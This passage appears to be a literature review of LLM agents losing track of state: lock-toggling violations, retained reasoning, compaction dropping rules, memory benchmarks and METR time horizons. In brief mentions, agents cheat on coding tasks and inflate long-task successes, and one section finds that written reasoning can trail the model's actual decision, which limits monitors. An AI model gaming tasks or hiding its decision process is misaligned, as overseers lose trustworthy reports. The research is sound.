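| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, own reasoning | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B's AUROC of 0.28 on the toggled files is worse than guessing, which means its answers leaned toward the value that used to be true. Linear probes of its activations also did worse on stale values, averaging 0.54 to 0.61 across layers, compared with about 0.9 on current values.

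Stale values nevertheless explain few of the violations in the main experiment. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the file's last written value was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the model could see the correct state. In the separate test, it reported such facts almost perfectly.

### Two jobs of reasoning

The experiments suggest that agents use reasoning for two separate tasks: working out the current state from the opening value and later toggles, and connecting that state to what they are allowed to do.

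The first job resembles closing a perception gap. Before reasoning, neither Qwen3-8B's answers nor its activations reliably gave the current value of a toggled file, although it could be worked out from the history. Strictly, calling this a perception gap also requires showing that the model can track the toggles without writing. The study did not test this, but a transformer can probably track a handful of toggles that way.

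The second job resembles closing a planning gap. The 106 violations on files plainly marked as locked fit this description, as does the failure of the accurate table. Mouseli and Moayedi found further evidence when they reversed the explicit statements about a file's lock inside finished reasoning. The model's answers about the lock shifted, but whether it moved the file changed in only one pair. In one edited trace, alpha.log was listed as unlocked, but the conclusion was still not to touch it, and Qwen3.5-9B left it alone. The action seems to follow the plan at the end of the reasoning more than the facts listed earlier.

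New evidence for the second job comes from the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, where gpt-oss-20b sees the whole grid at every step and has no history to track. They estimated a belief q(s) from the model's activations and a value g for each state from its choices. With T(s, a) as the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap of the chosen action aₜ is

R = maxₐ Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, a)) − Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, aₜ)).

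Reasoning improved the agent's actions, even though the belief about the state that the probe recovered became less certain. On average over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the value the agent lost by not taking the best action under its own estimated belief from 0.467 to 0.268. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of actions in unseen cases before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions.

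A larger model also improved when it could reason about rules between actions. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, a "think" tool for writing down a thought between other tool calls. The Decoder reported that in simulated airline customer service, the tool together with examples of how to reason raised performance by 54% over the baseline. The tool helped less without the examples, which Anthropic attributes to the complexity of the airline's policy. The result is consistent with reasoning helping an agent work out which actions are permitted given the facts, but the test did not measure whether Claude had the facts right.

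### Retained reasoning in larger models

Mouseli and Moayedi tested small models from one developer in a tiny environment, and never removed or summarized the history. The reasoning agent in their comparison also had more computation, although the results with the dots suggest that extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. Tests on other models mostly address the narrower question of what happens when an agent that reasons at every turn loses its earlier reasoning.

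Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multi-turn tool tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In their paper, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, they deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept all actions and results. MiniMax (2025) made a similar comparison with its own model, M2. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports one for GPT-5, and *SWE-AGILE* (2026) reports one for software repair. The table shows success rates or benchmark scores.

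| Model or study | Task | Earlier reasoning dropped | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | BFCL | 0.5 | 51.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | BFCL | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | BFCL | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 34.9 | 34.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | τ²-Bench, customer service | 64 | 87 |
| MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp, web research | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.2 | 69.4 |
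| GPT-5 | Tau-Bench Retail, customer service | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| *SWE-AGILE* | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 15.8 | 12.4 |

The near-zero effects for Qwen3 agree with the eight-turn lock episodes, but they don't hold for all models. Training might explain the difference. Qwen3's standard chat format removes earlier reasoning, while MiniMax designed M2 to carry it forward, so deleting it may put M2 in an unfamiliar situation. Li and colleagues also suspect training, but did not vary it. Size does not explain the difference, since the three 32-billion-parameter models range from no effect to almost total collapse.

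Results vary even for Qwen3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and a smaller Qwen3 model improve by roughly 3 to 5% on BFCL when they keep their earlier reasoning. An unchanged success rate can also hide extra tool calls. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its earlier reasoning, but it needed 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it.

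MiniMax attributes M2's losses to state drift, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats that explanation. The scores alone are not enough to confirm it, because the agent might equally have lost track of its plan, a constraint or what it had already tried. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) found a smaller loss on τ²-Bench, where its model scored 3 to 5 points lower when all earlier reasoning was removed than when it kept the reasoning it had written since the user's last message.

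How much an agent needs its old reasoning seems to depend on whether the same information exists elsewhere. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash carry out 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step they deleted about 80% of the reasoning blocks, choosing those that a second model could predict best. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent went on to derive something again, reason further or change its plan later in the task in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% once the conclusion was also in code, a file or a tool's output. In the lock test, the prompt always contains everything needed to recompute the state, so old reasoning adds little.

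Keeping all earlier reasoning can also hurt performance, as in *SWE-AGILE*. The agent in that comparison solved almost nothing with reasoning switched off, so generating new reasoning mattered far more than keeping the old. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered three of four average outcomes for Qwen3.8-Flash in open-ended conversations.

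There is advice for the strongest models of late 2026, but little public measurement. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, answers can get worse when the model loses its earlier reasoning, and it may spend more tokens repeating work. The guide gives no figures. None of these comparisons on larger models tests what happens when a note the model has kept becomes out of date.

### Does the written reasoning show what the agent acts on?

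The swaps show that written reasoning can determine an action, but not that it describes the decision faithfully. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications.

To find out when the decision forms, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. When they inserted reasoning from another decision, the forced move followed the inserted text, much as in the lock test. But in normal reasoning, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preferred move had almost always stopped changing before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier.

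Someone reading the reasoning would therefore often see the decision well after the model had made it. The facts stated in the reasoning are also an uncertain guide to the agent's actions, since reversing the statements about a lock almost never changed whether the agent moved the file. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test whether a monitor could use the reasoning to catch violations before they happen.

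## Do longer context windows and external memory stop an agent losing track?

In the lock-toggling test, the prompt always contained the whole history, so the agent could recompute the state at any time. In longer tasks, the history often doesn't fit in the prompt. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs of some current benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models' context windows hold. Developers can then use a model with a longer window, shorten the history, or store part of it elsewhere.

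An agent with a long history can be wrong about whether a file is locked for three reasons. The fact may be absent, because the agent never observed the last change or because a summary left it out. It may be present but not found, for instance because the agent doesn't open the memory file that contains it. Or the agent may act on an old message that says the file is locked, even though a later message in its prompt says it was unlocked. A longer context window or external memory can keep a fact from going missing, but neither makes the agent find the fact or notice that a later event has replaced it.

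### Summaries, retrieval and notes

The usual way to shorten a history is compaction. When the text approaches the limit, the program that runs the agent asks the model to summarize its work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps a short stretch of the most recent history word for word. Long tasks need several compactions, and *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes each one as

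S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t),

where S_{t−1} is the previous summary, Δ_t is what has happened since, and C is the summarizing step. Everything before the previous summary reaches the new one only through that summary.

In principle this need not do harm, since a correct note of the lock's current value could replace all earlier notices. But if the summary has the wrong value, the agent can no longer recount the notices to correct it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't detect such an error from the compacted context alone.

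Summaries can also make intentions look like facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot tell a plan that the summarizer wrote from a fact that the environment established. A line such as "next, archive the unlocked file" may outlast the lock value it was based on.

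Retrieval memory stores messages, or facts extracted from them, outside the prompt. For each question, it fetches a limited number of entries that share words with the question or are close to it in meaning. If the question is whether the log file is locked, the search will easily find the opening statement that the file is locked. But it may miss a notice that mentions only a toggle, or return both an old value and its replacement without showing which came later.

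Running notes are text the agent writes for itself, such as a to-do list or a file of findings. As in the lock test, they go out of date unless the agent revises them.

### Larger environments, same instructions

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well agents carry out the same instructions when they have to read more. It adapts 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting all of a student's final exams from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. Each task has environments of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, counting all the tool output an agent would need to read. There are five random versions of each task at each size, which makes 75 cases per size. A script checks the final state of the environment, and an attempt either succeeds completely or fails.

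| Model (context window) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (130K) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the decline occurs because the program cut off the oldest part of the history when it no longer fitted in the context window. That loss can't be the main explanation for Gemini 3 Flash, whose window is about four times the size of the largest environment. The tasks also get harder because a larger environment can have more courses and exams to copy correctly, and one wrong entry makes the whole attempt fail. The scores therefore reflect both the longer context and the extra work.

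The failures Zeng and colleagues describe fall mostly under the first two causes. In one, an agent had to list all products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped, so the relevant facts never entered its context. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models made few additional tool calls even though there was more to read. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The correct value was present and up to date, but the agent failed to carry it forward.

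They then compared ways of managing the context, at 128,000 tokens.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each figure comes from only 75 cases, so differences of a few points could be chance, and compaction had no clear effect in either direction. Memory files may have helped the two stronger models. Letting the model write programs that call the tools gave the most consistent improvement. A program can go through every page of a product list and return only the matches, so the model has less text to read and is less likely to stop early.

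A longer context does not help with a fact that the agent never observed. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (preprint, January 2026) compared an agent's written account of its situation with the true state after every step. Its measure, D, is the share of true facts that are missing from the account or wrong in it, and cumulative drift is the sum of D over all steps. The agent used gemma-2b-it, a very small model, on two simple tasks. A version that retained more of its earlier text drifted almost exactly as the standard version did.

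The experiment doesn't support the preprint's broad conclusion that natural language is a structurally limited way to represent state. The preprint attributes the drift to changes in the environment that the agent had not observed, such as a resource becoming unavailable. Retaining more old text could not have revealed those changes. In the terms used here, that is mainly a failure to gather information, not state drift. The evidence that the agent's reasoning stayed coherent is also thin, because the preprint measured coherence by the length of the reasoning.

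### What compaction drops

Compaction harms an agent less if the lost information still exists somewhere else. Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on long tasks that involved replicating a research paper, rebuilding a program or training a small model, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

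These agents kept their work in files, which they could reread after each compaction, but the rules of the task were only in the context. For the program-rebuilding task, the first message forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, so some of the increase may reflect which models were still compacting late in the run. The lost rules don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

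Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as an instruction not to touch a locked file.

In the same experiments, giving the agent a complete copy of its history on disk did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on paper replication. The agent could open the copy at any time, and the summary gave its location. The copy contains the facts that the summary omits, but the agent has to look for them, and an agent that doesn't know what its summary left out has little reason to do so.

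*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast between coding and search agents. Coding agents could draw on progress stored in their files, while search agents had most of their evidence only in the context. The paper also found that summaries distort the state of a task as well as omitting parts of it.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* examined how distortion in a summary affects an agent's next decision. It stopped agents at a decision point and sampled 24 possible next actions with the actual summary, with the history cut to the same length as the summary, and with the full history. Recent events that should have changed the agent's course had a weaker or distorted effect once they were summarized. The agent may then continue with finished work or stop before the task is done, even if the summary mentions every relevant event.

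### Removing the plan

A plan is an obvious thing to lose, because an agent writes it early and needs it for many steps. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Don't Persist*, asked whether an agent still carries its plan internally once the text is gone. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for household tasks in ALFWorld, then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan removed. At each step they measured how far the model's activations h differed between the two versions:

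plan signal = 1 − cos(h_with plan, h_without plan).

The signal fell from 0.453 one step after the plan to 0.110 at the next step. Mehta and Datta take this as evidence that the model rereads the plan from its context rather than maintaining it internally. The versions also differ in length and in the position of later text, so the signal is at best an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content.

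A separate test measured success on 30 tasks with five runs each.

| What the agent could see | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four recent messages | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan kept | 20.7% |
| The same, with the plan restored when a probe detected its decay | 24.7% |

The second agent lost almost everything else along with its plan, so the drop of 34.7 percentage points between the first two rows does not isolate the effect of losing the plan. Letting the agent keep its plan did not help. It probably needed its record of where it had been and what it had already found. The absolute figures are also dated, since *MemPlan* (2026) reports that agents using frontier models now come close to the maximum on ALFWorld.

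### Out-of-date facts in full view

To find failures that better storage cannot fix, one has to look at cases where the current fact is in the prompt. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, define state drift as acting on a stale or incomplete version of the state when the relevant fact is present in the context. They sorted the failures on existing benchmarks by asking a series of questions and stopping at the first that applied:

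- Is the correct fact missing from the context? This is a retrieval failure.
- Is the reference answer itself unclear? The fault lies in the benchmark.
- Did the agent give the wrong kind of answer? It failed to understand the question.
- Is the answer correct but in the wrong format? It is a formatting error.
- Should the agent have declined to answer, but made something up? It failed to abstain.
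- Did the agent state the current value and then draw the wrong conclusion? This is a reasoning failure.

A failure counted as drift only if none of these applied and the answer matched an outdated or wrongly applied version of the fact. A second pass then tried to reclassify every candidate and removed 32% to 47% of them.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Share due to drift |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, questions about past conversations | 36 | 44.4% |
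| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 16 | 62.5% |

The LongMemEval result is the most informative because this version of the test puts all the necessary conversations in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions. Drift caused 16 of those failures, which is only about 5% of all the questions.

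The drift labels are uncertain. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4 labeled 63.9% of the failures drift and GPT-4o labeled 55.6%. The published 44.4% counts only the failures that both labeled drift. The two judges agreed in 69.4% of cases, and their agreement corrected for chance was κ = 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two passes by DeepSeek-V4 alone, the paper reports 77.8% agreement and κ = 0.67. These figures can't both be right, because κ for a yes-or-no decision with 77.8% agreement is at most about 0.58. Two people also labeled 12 cases, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. One found drift in 1 case and the other in 3, while the judge found it in 6. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

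Their definition also includes more than stale values. In their main example, a user mentions a 5-gallon fish tank, a new 20-gallon tank and, once in passing, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. Asked for the total including the child's tank, the agent answers two instead of three. No later event had replaced any of these facts; the agent failed to find one that was present. Drift was more common among failures on questions that combine several conversations (10 of 14) than on questions about updated facts (2 of 8).

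Fan and colleagues therefore built StateMemBench, in which they control what makes each question hard. It has 322 questions about 234 invented conversations on research, shopping and personal finance. For each question, a program computes the right answer from the sequence of changes, and also the wrong answer a reader would give by following a simple habit, such as repeating the most frequently mentioned value. Most conversations have only about 3,000 tokens and the long ones at most 15,000, so every current model can read them whole. With the full conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave that wrong answer to 64.0%.

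External memory brought little improvement. The best existing memory system with the same model scored 19.9%, and a plain search by meaning scored 20.5%. Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, scored 36.3%. It turns each message into short records, marks a record as superseded when a later message replaces it, and flags any records that depend on the old one. When answering a question, the model sees only the records still in force. Marking superseded records helped most, raising the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. The scores are low partly because the questions were designed to defeat simple reading habits, which StateMem also targets. All the models also answered with reasoning switched off.

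### Reasoning and explicit state tracking

Fan and colleagues tested whether drift is just a lack of reasoning by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 LongMemEval questions with and without its reasoning mode. Accuracy was 84.0% without reasoning and 76.0% with it. Their explicit state tracking, by contrast, improved results on the same benchmark.

Fifty questions are too few to show that reasoning is useless or harmful here. Reasoning corrected 3 wrong answers but made 7 right ones wrong. If it had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time (p = 0.34). With only ten changed answers, the split would have had to be 9 to 1 or more to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 4. Reasoning also had little room to help, because the model failed only eight questions without it.

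The contrast with state tracking is also weaker than it looks. The test prompt told the model to list, in order and in at most 250 words, every value that a relevant fact has had, and then to answer by fixed rules, such as later values replacing earlier ones. A control prompt supplied the same text and allowed the same length but asked only for relevant information. The table gives averages over six memory and retrieval systems, calculated from the published results on 60 questions per benchmark.

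| Benchmark and model | System alone | Control prompt | State-tracking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMemBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 16% | 30% | 58% |
| StateMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 26% | 23% | 41% |
| LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% | 46% | 48% |

In the last row, which uses the same model and benchmark as the reasoning test, the control prompt accounts for almost all of the improvement. Both prompts also gave the model the full conversation, while the systems alone gave it only the pieces they had retrieved. On StateMemBench, by contrast, listing the successive values raised accuracy by about 20 to 28 points over the control.

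Writing out a chain of values before answering is itself a kind of reasoning, with instructions about what to write. This makes the results easier to reconcile with the lock-toggling test, where reasoning greatly reduced violations but filler and reasoning about another episode did not. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether the model reasons at all. The tasks also differ, since the lock test has a handful of files and a rule to apply, while many LongMemEval questions require collecting scattered facts. The model answered the fish-tank question correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. Running StateMemBench with ordinary reasoning switched on would be a more direct test, but nobody has done this yet.

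A summary's usefulness also depends on whether the model knows what the summary is for when writing it. When the model had to write its 250-word summary before seeing the question, accuracy fell below that of the memory systems alone, and drift was more frequent than under any other condition. Compaction has the same problem, because the summarizer doesn't know what the agent will need next.

### False notes in long games

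Some false notes in an agent's memory were already wrong when the agent wrote them. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent summarized its actions every 100 turns, compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model read the agent's context and looked for mistakes.

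In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea. The report calls this problem "context poisoning". Once a false statement is in the goals and summaries, the agent keeps pursuing impossible aims, and the error can take a very long time to undo. The second copy of the model did not reliably prevent this, and some of the fixations came from its advice.

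For the next run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several such errors but may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge. The model could read over a million tokens, but once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. Google describes this observation as anecdotal.

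Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models had similar trouble. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes an early run in which Claude took 78 hours to get out of one cave, despite having a knowledge base and a second Claude that helped maintain it. Later versions finished the game. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, and to better tools, such as one for saving screenshots. The later agents still got stuck often, and *On Getting Unstuck* names wrong assumptions as a common cause.

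These accounts can't show how much of the progress came from better notes, because the models and their tools changed together. Vision may also have mattered, and a comment on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* calls it a big factor. Google's agent depended on vision less. It received data directly from the game's memory, and in one stretch it played about as well with the images removed.

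## How fast does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

The agents in these games took thousands of actions, so even a rare error was likely to happen at some point. In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right with 99% probability completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising that probability to 99.9% raises the completion rate to 90%.

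Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Correct per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

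Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues call the diminishing returns on short tests an illusion.

### A constant failure rate per minute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures a task's length by how long the people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent runs for two hours.

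Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent's success declines with task length t in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula pⁿ again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also fixes all the other horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times T₅₀, the 90% horizon 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

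In METR's data from early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two, 0.25, was close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant failure rate, given the noise. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 6%. People may be better at repairing mistakes, although a mixture of stronger and weaker performers would produce the same pattern.

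A reply, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, describes a different model that fits about as well. It treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, in which longer tasks are stronger opponents. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length t is T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t), which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of T₅₀. Since this model doesn't assume a chain of subtasks, the shape of the curve is not evidence for one.

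Hamilton (2026) added one parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t / T₅₀)^κ).

The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate model in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

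METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, allow a rough check. They are 137 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Starting from the 50% figure, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and κ = 0.6 predicts 21 minutes.

The formulas' predictions differ much more at high reliability. For GPT-5, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while κ = 0.6 gives 7 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

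The measured failure rate can fall even if agents do not get better as they work, because METR compares different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of the tasks, and a 10% chance on the rest. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, although its failure rate never changes within any task. If its chance were 50% per hour on every task, it would succeed on only 25% of two-hour tasks. GPT-5 showed a similar mixture on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, where it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

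The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

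### The newest time horizons

METR's corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model solves nearly all of METR's tasks and few of them are very long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models of late 2026 have no comparable figure.

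An agent can have a long time horizon at a 50% success rate without having a long one at 80%. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did very well at 50% but was only average at 80%. Cheating also inflates results on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In METR's fit since 2023, horizons double about every 129 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

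METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

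Agents are also unreliable on long tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's use of coding agents in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data for equally capable models. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other ratios imply actual 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

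A constant failure rate does not fit an agent that finishes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks but needs tasks of 12 minutes to reach 80%. A likely reason is the mix of tasks. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If an agent fails at more than a fifth of its work for reasons unrelated to length, shorter tasks will not get it to 80%. Some tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

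### Errors that lead to more errors

METR's data show how often agents fail, but not what happens from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan or because they cannot keep carrying out a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total. The test measures only execution, because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up). It also tests state tracking, because the running total is a state that changes at every turn.

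The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though the small ones already knew how to do a single step. Accuracy per turn also fell as runs went on, much as Allchin's Qwen2.5 models tracked counters worse over 24 steps than over 8.

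Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length had some effect. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

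Larger models can handle long histories, but earlier errors still make them less accurate. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve this problem, but removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

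Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong. They did not refer to those answers in their reasoning, and training on reward may also have made them less inclined to imitate earlier text. Similarly, in the lock-toggling test, fresh reasoning made agents respond better to changes that had made their notes out of date.

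Reasoning also increased the number of steps that a model could handle in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Sinha and colleagues then searched for the largest number of words that each reasoning model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Steps per error, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,800 |
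| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

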